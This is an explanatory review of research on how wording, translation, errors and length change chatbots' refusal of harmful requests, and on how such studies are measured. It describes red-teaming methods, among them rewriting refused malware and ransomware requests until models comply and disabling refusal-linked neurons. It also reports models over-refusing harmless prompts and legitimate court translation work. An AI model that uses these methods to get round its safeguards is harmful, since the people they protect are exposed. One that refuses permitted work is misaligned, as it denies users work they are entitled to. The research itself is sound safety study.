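# How wording, grammar and length affect whether chatbots refuse harmful requests

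## What refusal training does and what counts as a change of wording

Developers train the language models behind chatbots to refuse requests for help with fraud, weapons, harassment and other harms, and to answer the rest. They do this mostly with examples, so a model could end up refusing harmful requests that are worded like those examples but answering the same requests when they are worded differently. Researchers test for this by changing the grammar, spelling, dialect or length of a request and counting how often the model still refuses. These are changes of *surface form*, meaning how a request is written rather than what it asks for.

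### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A common English word is usually a single token, while a rare or misspelt word tends to break into several, so a typo that barely affects a human reader can noticeably change the model's input.

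*Pretraining* comes first and takes most of the text and time. The model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of documents, and developers adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full figures because the Allen Institute for AI released the project's data and code along with the models. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, including crawled web text and academic PDFs. For the larger of the two model sizes, pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine.

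A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions of the same kind, since documents contain both. *Post-training* trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Ettinger and colleagues did this in three fairly standard steps. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example requests with good replies and raises the probability of those replies. Preference tuning uses two replies to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training rewards the ones that pass some check.

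Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, show what the first two steps do to refusal. They worked in Arabic with five small models from the Qwen, Llama, Fanar and ALLaM families. When they fine-tuned on refusals alone, the models soon refused nearly everything: three of the five were turning down more than 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth training step, and the other two by the thirtieth. Mixing in helpful replies to harmless requests repaired much of the damage. The mixtures they selected refused roughly 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14–23% of harmless ones. (A refusal of a harmless request is a *false refusal*.)

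They then added preference pairs, which ranked a refusal above a harmful reply when the request was harmful and a helpful reply above a refusal when it was harmless. On Qwen2.5-7B, this cut false refusals from 18.6% to 13.7% but also lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by about three points. On Llama-3-8B, the same kind of data raised both rates, with false refusals going from 22.0% to 31.3%.

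Refusal training adjusts a model's parameters until refusals are likely after one set of texts and unlikely after another. It doesn't include a definition of harm, so the model can learn to refuse based on any feature that separates the two sets. Trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026), a model that had just undergone safety fine-tuning apologised and declined to answer an ordinary maths word problem.

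Some developers add written principles to the training. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude uses a long document of principles to critique and revise its own replies during training. This reduces the reliance on human feedback, but the training prompts are still worded in particular ways.

Refusal also doesn't work the same way in every model, so a finding about wording in one model is weak evidence about another that was trained differently. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied three post-training methods to three models and found that the method changed how the model computes refusal internally. Training on written-out safety reasoning produced a distinct pattern in all three models. Pretraining can also affect refusal. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a model that received safety text late in pretraining lost less of its refusal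 during later preference tuning than a matching model that received ordinary web text. OpenAI has also partly changed what it trains models to do. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), its o3 model had refusal training, while GPT-5 Thinking had "safe-completion" training, which aims for a reply that serves the user's need but leaves out the harmful detail.

### Refusals, partial answers and filters

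Checking for an apology is not enough to tell whether a reply is a refusal. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) judge replies by their content in *SORRY-Bench*, a broad test of refusal. A reply with substantial material that helps with the harmful request counts as compliance even if it opens with "I'm sorry", and one that opens with "Sure" but gives nothing useful counts as a refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, add a category for partial compliance. Of the replies from 16 models to 200 harmful prompts, 4% complied partially and 17% complied fully.

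A drop in refusals does not mean an equal rise in harmful answers. Zbib and colleagues had people read 44 replies that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, and only 25 were harmful. The other 19 were muddled, partly refused, or turned to something safe.

A refusal may come from a separate filter instead of the chatbot itself. Companies often place a *guard model* around a chatbot, which is a second model that screens prompts, replies or both. *WildGuard* (2024) is a public example, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B that labels whether a prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. People use "guardrails" both for such filters and for refusal trained into the chatbot, but a change of wording could defeat one without affecting the other. In Li and colleagues' data, 2% of requests ended in an error showing that a safety filter had blocked them,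 so the model had not refused. When Zbib and colleagues added the guard model Llama Guard 3 to Fanar-1-9B, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 74.7% to 82.2%, with no change to Fanar's own parameters.

This is one reason research on wording relies on *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. A researcher can run such a model with no filter around it, keep the version fixed, and look at its internal activity. (Olmo 3 is "fully open", with its training data published as well.) Researchers therefore study the most-used commercial chatbots less, and those chatbots' filters make the results harder to interpret.

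### Distribution shift and mismatched generalisation

Machine-learning systems often do well on inputs like their training data and worse on others. A difference between the inputs in training and those in use is called a *distribution shift*. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) repeats a standard example, an image classifier that separates water birds from land birds by checking for water in the background. It does well on ducks on ponds but misclassifies the same ducks on a lawn.

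In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) applied this idea to refusal and called it *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so the model learns to understand many kinds of input that no refusal example covered. When a harmful request arrives in one of those forms, the model can still follow the instruction but may not refuse it. They offered this as a hypothesis, alongside another about conflicts between a model's training goals. To support it, they built inputs on this principle that got harmful answers from the GPT-4 and Claude models of early 2023.

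The hypothesis applies only when the model can still understand the request. If the text is too garbled to follow, the reply is useless and therefore harmless. Any risk comes from inputs that the model understands but that are unlike those in its safety training. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models may widen the gap between what a model understands and what its safety training covers, because they can read more kinds of input, unless safety training broadens too.

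Their inputs were far stranger than a clumsy sentence, though, and later work suggests that the gap varies widely between models. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated English requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, into 60 languages. They measured *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct's ASR rose from 0% on the original English to an average of 13.7% after translation, as mismatched generalisation would predict. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5% in both cases. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had the highest ASR in English, at 13.0%, but fell to 5.3% after translation. The hypothesis does not predict that drop without some further explanation specific to Llama.

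Unfamiliar writing can also make a model refuse too much. Many Arabic speakers type in Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters. When Zbib and colleagues rewrote their test prompts in Arabizi, three of the five models refused only 22.9%, 30.0% and 43.8% of the harmful ones. The other two did better on harmful prompts but refused 45.0% and 49.6% of the harmless ones, which a test using only harmful prompts would have missed. Extra safety training in standard Arabic raised refusal of harmful Arabizi prompts in all five models, but none reached 90%. These figures are rough, since the prompts were synthetic and the model that labelled the replies was right only 77.5% of the time on Arabizi.

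The same pattern may extend beyond text. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusal learned in text does not always carry over when a model controls a robot, but the study was small and used one wording per task.

### Three claims about wording

Translating a request or writing it in a different alphabet is a large change. In ordinary English, the question is whether much smaller changes matter. "Wording affects refusal" is too vague to test, so we split it into three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. We illustrate them by rewriting a harmless request, *Tell me how to get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt*, once for each claim.

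- The grammar claim: correct but less common grammar weakens refusal. *Were one to have spilled red wine on a cotton shirt, by what means might one get the stain out?*
- The error claim: mistakes and non-standard language weaken refusal. *how u get redwine stane outta coton shirt*
- The length claim: length or complexity weakens refusal. *I have a cotton shirt that I wore to my sister's birthday dinner on Saturday, and somewhere between the main course and the cake a glass of red wine went over, so there is now a stain on the left sleeve, which I have not yet touched because I was afraid of making it worse, and what I would like to know is how to get it out.*

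Mismatched generalisation gives some reason to expect all three claims to hold, but through different gaps in the training data. The grammar claim depends on safety examples clustering in a few sentence types. This is at least plausible, because every harmful prompt in AdvBench, a set that researchers use for both training and testing, is an imperative, as Xie and colleagues point out. The error claim holds only if the safety examples contain fewer errors than the text people type. Examples that a developer collects from real conversations may already include many typos, in which case the error claim could be false for that model even if the grammar claim is true. Length could also matter for a possible reason that doesn't apply to grammar or errors, which is that the harmful part of a long prompt is a small share of what the model reads.

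Popular accounts tend to blur these claims. Press reports in August 2025 that run-on sentences get past safeguards mixed the claim about errors with the one about length, since a run-on sentence is both ungrammatical and long. Each claim also assumes the effect runs in a particular direction, but the Arabizi result suggests it can run the other way.

### Where wording ends and content begins

All three claims assume that the request itself stays the same. Suppose the user writes, *I restore costumes for a museum; how do I get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt?* The grammar and spelling are ordinary, but the model now has new information about who is asking. For some requests, that information ought to matter. A pharmacist's question about dangerous drug combinations, for example, may deserve a fuller answer than an anonymous one. Even if the user is lying about their profession, a model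 that responds to it is reacting to information about the user, which is quite different from reacting to a missing comma.

Adding persuasive reasons to a request also changes its content rather than its wording. Knowledge at Wharton's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes a study of 126,000 conversations with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which found that ordinary persuasion techniques can get past the models' protections. Because persuasion changes the content, that finding is not evidence for any of the three claims. Xie and colleagues rewrite each of 440 harmful instructions in 20 ways, and they group writing styles (questions, slang, dialect, misspelling) separately from persuasion techniques.

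*Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal as a model that refuses according to intent and ignores presentation. Testing a model against that ideal requires rewrites that keep the intent the same, and few do so perfectly. The long version of the shirt request adds a birthday dinner and a worried owner. Slang hints at the writer's age or region. A change of tense can alter the request more. *How did people get wine out of cotton?* could be a question about history, so a model might reasonably answer it differently.

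## How researchers test whether wording changes refusals

In the standard experiment, researchers take a set of harmful requests, rewrite each one without changing what it asks for, and give every version to the same model. They then label the replies, compare them across versions of each request, and repeat the test on harmless requests. Each step can introduce an error that looks like an effect of wording.

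### Choosing and rewriting the requests

Most researchers draw on public collections of harmful requests such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and the mix of topics can strongly affect the results. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 requests from those two collections 20 times each on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. He called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies fell into the same category (refusal, partial compliance or compliance). He found that 89.3% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the self-harm requests. A collection with many copyright requests would make almost any rewording appear to have a large effect.

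The number of requests matters too. If a model gives harmful answers to 10 out of 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. If rewriting the requests raises the count from 10 to 14, the increase could easily be due to chance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier warnings that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons.

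Some researchers keep only requests that the model refused on a first try. This makes failures easy to count, but any later change can only be from a refusal to a harmful answer. The model will usually refuse a request that has a 4% chance of getting a harmful answer, so it stays in the test. If the researcher then sends it 25 more times without changing a word, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 64%.

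Rewriting is harder than it sounds, because a chatbot asked to rephrase a harmful request may refuse or tone it down. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, avoided this by preparing all their rewrites in advance and sending identical text to every model. They made four new versions of each of 370 requests:

- a paraphrase, which they got by machine-translating the request into another language and back
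- a Chinese translation
- a mixture of English and Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question

Translation software and a rule-based program, neither of which refuses anything, produced the first three. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the indirect questions.

They then had a second model rate whether each rewrite kept the harmful intent. It passed 92–94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixtures but only 82.4% of the indirect questions, some of which had softened into abstract queries. A softened request tends to get a harmless reply, which makes the model look safer than it is. A rewrite that adds detail can make the model look less safe than it is. These changes in meaning are easy to miss when the rewriting is automatic. In *WALLEDEVAL*, Gupta, Yau and colleagues (2024) built nine automatic rewriters for safety tests but left one out of their harmless-prompt test because it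 did not preserve the prompts' meaning.

### Sampling and labelling the replies

The software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. A setting called *temperature* controls the amount of randomness. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token (*greedy decoding*), which makes replies nearly repeatable. In Larsen's test, with the wording unchanged, between 5% and 12% of requests changed category across five greedy runs, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% did.

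Researchers need to re-run the original prompt to see how often the outcome changes by chance. Zhou and colleagues did this five times per request on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0. DeepSeek-V3's text differed in 98% of the repeats, but none of the 370 requests went from a safe reply to a harmful one on either model. Random sampling therefore can't explain the changes they found in those two models after rewriting the requests. They didn't run this check on the other three models.

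Researchers then label each reply as a refusal or as harmful compliance. Most use a *judge model*, a language model that reads the reply and assigns the label. When Zhou and colleagues tried simple phrase-matching instead, it flagged fewer than 1% of replies as harmful and missed most of the harmful ones.

Researchers check a judge by comparing its labels with a person's or another judge's. Raw agreement can be misleading because most replies are safe. On a sample of 250 replies, the two judges that Zhou and colleagues used agreed 95.2% of the time about which were harmful. But one of them marked only 21 as harmful, so a judge that called every reply safe would have agreed with it 91.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two judges had a kappa of 0.67. The main judge agreed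 more closely with a human annotator, with a kappa of 0.86 on 185 replies. Their agreement was nearly as high on Chinese replies as on English ones.

A judge that does well on one set of replies may do badly on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's replies do worse on other models' replies and on the distorted text that unusual prompts can produce. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise explicit harms such as violence fairly well but are poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

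Judge errors that depend on style are the most worrying for research on wording. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of a reply could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of both the original and the rewritten requests, but answers the rewritten ones in a different style. If the judge misses 5% of harmful answers in the first style and 29% in the second, the measured rates of harmful answers will be 19.0% and 14.2%. The rewrite would seem to have made the model safer, although it had changed only the style of the answers.

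A judge model can also label identical replies differently. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts in Larsen's study, and his judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels to 9 of those sets. How researchers count partial answers makes a larger difference. When Larsen used three categories (refusal, partial compliance and compliance), 24.9% of requests changed category at least once in 20 runs, averaged over his four models. That fell to 17.8% when he counted partial compliance as compliance and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal.

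### Comparing pairs and testing harmless requests

A paired design compares each request with its own rewrite, because some requests are far more likely than others to get a harmful answer. If researchers tested one set of requests in plain English and a different set in slang, they could not tell whether a difference in refusals came from the slang or from the requests. Requests that get the same outcome both times provide no evidence about the effect of wording, so the analysis uses only those whose outcome changes.

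If wording made no difference, about half the replies that switch between safe and harmful should go each way. In Zhou and colleagues' test, 26 replies switched when GPT-4o-mini received the requests in Chinese, 24 from safe to harmful and two from harmful to safe. By McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 95,000 attempts.

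The researchers ran the test for all 20 combinations of model and rewrite. With that many tests, one is likely to look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. Six results remained significant. Rewriting reduced harmful answers in five of them and increased harmful answers in one, the Chinese translation on GPT-4o-mini. The tests could detect only fairly lopsided splits, so they may have missed smaller effects.

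Zhou and colleagues also tested whether rewriting causes false refusals by applying the same rewrites to the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a standard test set. For 6–18% of these prompts, depending on the model, the model answered the original wording but refused at least one rewrite. Rewriting changed the reply from safe to harmful for 5–13% of harmful requests. It may therefore make models less predictable in general rather than specifically less safe. The comparison is only rough, though, because the harmful and harmless prompts covered different topics.

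### How the metric shapes the headline

Researchers compute attack success rates in several ways. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer in Zhou and colleagues' test. The average over rewrites was calculated from their figures.

| Model | Original wording | Average of the four rewrites | Highest single version | Any of the five versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
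| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.6 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 9.0 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is correct to say either that rewriting cut harmful answers by more than a third or that it nearly doubled them, depending on how they are counted. No rewrite had a higher rate of harmful answers than the original wording, but different requests got harmful answers in different versions, so the total across versions was much larger than the total for any one version. The last column gives this combined figure, which can never be lower than the first column because it includes the original wording. It measures whether at least one version of a request would get through, not whether a particular kind of wording weakens refusal.

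Repeated tries have a similar effect. ASR@10 counts a request as a success if any of ten tries gets a harmful answer. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, all ten fail with probability (1 − *p*)^10, and so

ASR@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

Over ten independent tries, a 2% chance of success per try becomes about 18%, and a 10% chance becomes about 65%, so an eight-point difference between two wordings grows to 47 points. Differences between high rates shrink instead, because chances of 50% and 90% per try both become more than 99%. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) report that the gap between commands and the worst grammatical form for Gemma-2 2B was 24 points with greedy decoding and 60 points on ASR@10.

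ASR@10 also depends on how the risk is spread over the requests. Suppose a model gives harmful answers on 10% of single tries. ASR@10 is 65% if every request has the same 10% chance, but only 10% if one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do. Temperature can change this spread. Using 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the average single-try rate hardly moved except at the highest temperatures, while the chances for individual prompts became much more varied. They liken comparing different kinds of success rate to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another.

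ASR@10 is a sensible measure of what a persistent user could get, but it is little use for judging what happens when someone asks only once. It also isn't equivalent to a single-try rate from another study, so the two shouldn't be compared directly.

Reporting only the worst rewrite also biases the result upwards. If seven rewrites all have a true rate of 10% and each is tested once on 100 requests, the highest measured rate will average about 14% by chance. Klerings and colleagues reselected the worst form in each random resample of their prompts, so their confidence intervals reflect the selection, but the estimate is still biased upwards. Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the worst rewrite on one half of the requests and measuring it on the other half.

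### Twenty-five rewrites of a refused request

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) shows how much two summaries of the same data can differ. The prompts were direct requests for harmful output, mostly related to malicious software, although "prompt injection" usually means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. Heverin started with 66 requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused, and rewrote each one 25 times. One reply was blank, which left 3,274 runs. He sorted the replies by hand into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance.

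GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the rewrites and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But each original request had 25 rewrites, and GPT-4o at least partly complied with one or more of them for 27.7% of the requests. GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%. Heverin concludes that testing a single prompt overestimates safety.

On GPT-4o, 4.4% of rewrites failed, and 27.7% of requests (18 of 65) failed at least once. If every rewrite had carried the same independent 4.4% chance of failure, about 67% of requests would have failed at least once. The lower actual figure means that failures clustered in certain requests. Those 18 requests failed about four times each on average.

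The rewrites came in five families. They gave the model a role, changed the amount of detail requested, added limits such as asking for a high-level description, put the request in a hypothetical, or made it more abstract. The family had a statistically significant but small effect. Heverin measured its size with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association):

V = √(χ² / (*n* × *m*)),

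where χ² measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if family made no difference, *n* is the number of runs, and *m* is one less than the number of rows or columns in the table of counts, whichever is smaller. With three outcomes and five families, *m* is 2. For GPT-4o, χ² was 20.48 over 1,625 runs, so V was 0.079. For GPT-4.1 it was 0.088.

The kind of output requested mattered more. Requests for ransomware-related text, such as ransom notes, failed in 16.0% of runs on GPT-4o and 24.0% on GPT-4.1. Requests for code that records keystrokes failed in 6.7% and 9.3% of runs, and requests for malware code never failed on either model. The pattern held when Heverin accounted for the dependence between rewrites of the same request. Still, a single request per model could have produced the ransomware-text rates (4 and 6 failures out of 25), so this comparison may rest on very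 few requests.

Heverin also proposes a measure called *refusal boundary entropy*, which describes how mixed the outcomes are among the rewrites of one request. It is the Shannon entropy of the three outcomes,

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of replies in each category. If all 25 replies are refusals, H is 0. With 24 refusals and one compliance, the shares are 0.96 and 0.04. The refusals contribute 0.96 × 0.059 ≈ 0.057 and the compliance contributes 0.04 × 4.644 ≈ 0.186, so H is about 0.24 bits. An even split among the three categories gives the maximum, log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits. The median request scored 0 on both models. When Heverin pooled all the replies, GPT-4o scored 0.293 bits and GPT-4.1 scored 0.346.

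The measure is weak as a safety score because it doesn't show whether a chatbot mostly refuses or mostly complies. A request with 24 compliances and one refusal scores 0.24 bits, the same as one with 24 refusals and one compliance. A request that always gets a harmful answer scores 0, the same as one that never does. The pooled version is calculated entirely from the overall percentages, so it adds no information to them.

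The study has larger problems as evidence about wording. Asking for less detail or for a high-level description changes what the user wants, so some of the "compliance" may have been a reasonable answer to a milder request. Giving the model a role also adds context. Heverin kept only requests that the models had already refused and reports no re-runs of the unchanged prompts, so some of the failures could have come from random sampling. Both models also predate safe-completion training. The failures are real, but the study can't show how many resulted from wording alone.

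### How much of the variation is chance

Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, directly measured how much refusals vary by chance. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to translate and summarise rulings, some of which describe violent and sexual crimes in detail. Models sometimes refuse this legitimate work or attach a warning to it. The researchers wrote 5,200 prompts for this kind of work and ran each three times at temperature 0.7 on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 20B, Apertus 70B, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B. They counted a reply as a reaction if it contained a refusal or a disclaimer.

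| Reactions in three identical runs | Share of prompt–model combinations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.1% |
| 1 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 6.0% |

About two-thirds of the combinations that ever produced a reaction did so in only one or two of their three runs. Wuhrmann and colleagues split the variance of the outcome into differences between combinations and differences among runs of the same combination. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The overall reaction rate was 11.9%, which gives a total variance of about 0.105. A combination with one or two reactions in three runs has a variance of 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.222. Such combinations made up 12.9% of all combinations, so the average variance within combinations was about 0.029. This is 27% of the total variance, and it comes from sampling alone, since neither the prompt nor the model changed between those runs.

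The 27% figure is probably too low, because a prompt with a 10% chance of a reaction will show none in three runs 73% of the time and so look stable. The usual statistical correction for small numbers of runs would raise the figure to about 41%. Neither number applies directly to harmful requests, because the tasks tested were legitimate and the outcome included disclaimers.

If a researcher ran each of these prompts twice without changing it, the outcome would differ for about 8.6% of them. If the second run used a rewrite, with only one run per wording, the researcher could mistake these chance differences for effects of the new wording. Chance affects the average rate over thousands of prompts much less, because changes in the two directions tend to cancel. But it can only increase the number of requests that failed *at least once*.

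The number of runs needed depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the label from a single run with the majority label from five. They matched 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0, where using three runs raised the match to only 94.8%. A single greedy run per version can therefore support a claim about averages, but a claim that a particular rewrite changed the outcome for a particular request needs repeated runs of both versions, with an equal number for each.

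## How a model decides to refuse

The first few tokens of a model's reply largely determine whether it refuses or answers. Researchers can read the scores the model gave those tokens, and in an open-weight model they can trace the scores back to the internal activity that produced them. This can show whether a model that answers a reworded request no longer represents it as harmful, or still does but answers anyway.

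### The first token of the reply

Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a *logit*. The software converts the logits into probabilities, and each extra point makes a token about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. Refusals tend to open with tokens such as "I" or "Sorry", and compliant replies with tokens such as "Sure" or "Here". Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, reduce the choice to one number, the *logit gap*:

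F = mean logit of refusal openers − mean logit of compliance openers.

A positive F predicts a refusal and a negative F predicts an answer. The invented numbers below show how rewording a request could change the sign of F.

| First token | Logit, original wording | Logit, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| I | 14 | 12 |
| Sorry | 12 | 9 |
| Sure | 10 | 11 |
| Here | 9 | 12.5 |
| **F** | **13 − 9.5 = 3.5** | **10.5 − 11.75 = −1.25** |

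If these were the only four tokens available, the model sampling at temperature 1 would open with a refusal token about 98% of the time for the original wording and 34% for the new one. With greedy decoding, its first token would change from "I" to "Here".

The rewording lowered F by 4.75 points. If a request started with an F of 8, the same drop would leave it at 3.25, and the model would probably still refuse. Rewording should therefore matter most for requests that start with a low F. That would fit Heverin's finding that failures clustered in certain requests, though the clustering could have other causes.

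F is a summary and can be wrong. If "I" scored 13, "Sorry" scored 6, and both compliance tokens scored 10, F would be −0.5 even though "I" was the most likely opening. Liu and colleagues found that the sign of F matched what Qwen, Llama and Gemma models did on 94–100% of harmful prompts. But models refuse most plainly worded harmful prompts anyway. Qwen3-4B refused 14 of the 16 prompts in the main analysis, so always predicting refusal would have been right for 87.5% of them.

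### Shallow safety alignment

The opening of a reply matters because the rest tends to follow from it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed this with pretrained models that had no safety training. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2 7B produced harmful text for 68.6% and Gemma 7B for 85.4%. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had learned in pretraining that people who open with an apology and decline to do something rarely go on to do it.

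Safety training can therefore work mostly by making the model more likely to open with a refusal. The chat versions of these models rely on stock openings. Llama-2 7B Chat began its responses to 96.1% of the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

To see how deep the training went, Qi and colleagues fed the same harmful answers to the pretrained and chat versions and compared their predictions at each position. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

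D = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is a token's probability in the chat model and *q* its probability in the pretrained model. Suppose the pretrained model opens with "I" 20% of the time and "Sure" 80%, and safety training changes this to 90% and 10%. D is then about 1.15. If training moves a later choice between two tokens from 45/55 to 50/50, D is only about 0.005. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The researchers call this *shallow safety alignment*.

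"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" suggests that ordinary training methods make refusal depend mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. People writing example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, so supervised fine-tuning contains no such cases. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with refusals almost never writes a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalise what would follow. The model is therefore much less likely to refuse once a harmful answer has begun. When a reply already contained the start of a harmful answer, the tested chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

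These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. A reasoning model reasons in writing before it replies, so the first tokens it produces do not determine whether it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports that GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning could switch it from complying to refusing, or the reverse.

### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

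A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part contains thousands of *neurons*, each of which adds its own fixed pattern to the list when active. The numbers at any point are the model's *activations*.

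Liu and colleagues looked for the neurons that produce the logit gap. They ran 16 harmful prompts through Qwen3-4B twice, once as written and once with key words garbled. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activity by the strength with which it pushes F up or down. The product is large only for neurons that both react to the garbling and affect the gap. Disabling the top 50 of the model's 350,208 feed-forward neurons cut the gap by 64% on those prompts and by 57% on 200 others from HarmBench. Disabling 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the gap by 0.2%.

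Disabling the 50 neurons changed the format of 80% of the replies to the 520 prompts in AdvBench. Only three replies complied with the harmful request, and all three included disclaimers. The most common change, on 296 prompts, was from a stock refusal to a warning that the act is illegal and unethical. Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons control how the model words its refusal, and that something else determines whether it refuses. The model still gave these warnings when they disabled 500 neurons, which they take as a sign that the warnings come from pretraining.

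Their employer's summary could easily give readers a different impression, that the 50 neurons control whether Qwen3-4B refuses. Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, writes that refusal "lives in a thin template layer" that an attacker with access to the model's internals could disable. It cites the 80% figure but leaves out the three harmful replies, and it recommends the company's own filters.

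The paper's own evidence is also somewhat unclear. On 96 of the 520 prompts, the reply became hard to classify, and some of these replies began as an article or story but did not continue that way. In a separate test on the 16 original prompts, disabling the same number of neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into "compliance". That test used only the first 60 tokens of each reply and probably counted warnings as compliance, which would explain most of the conflict with the figure of three in 520.

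Other models organise refusal differently. Disabling the 50 top-ranked neurons cut the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, compared with 61% in Qwen3-4B in the same comparison. It had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Disabling 1,000 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B ended all 12 of its refusals but also degraded about half of its replies.

Looking only at the first token also has a limit in Llama, because "I can" and "I can't" both start with "I". When the neurons tied to the opening "I" were disabled, Llama-3.1-8B complied with none of 16 prompts. When those tied to the third token, the "'t" in "can't", were disabled, it complied with 14. Disabling the neurons for all of the first four tokens together made it comply with only one, which is hard to explain if each group acts independently.

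### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

Most research on refusal concerns patterns across many neurons. The activations for one token form a list of thousands of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a combination of changes to those numbers. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

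A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. If its predictions are accurate on new requests, the activations contain that information. But the model may not use it, so a probe alone cannot explain a refusal.

*Steering* tests whether a direction in a model's activations causes refusals. Researchers add or remove the direction while the model runs and see whether the reply changes. They need to compare the result with random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance can change whether the model refuses a borderline request.

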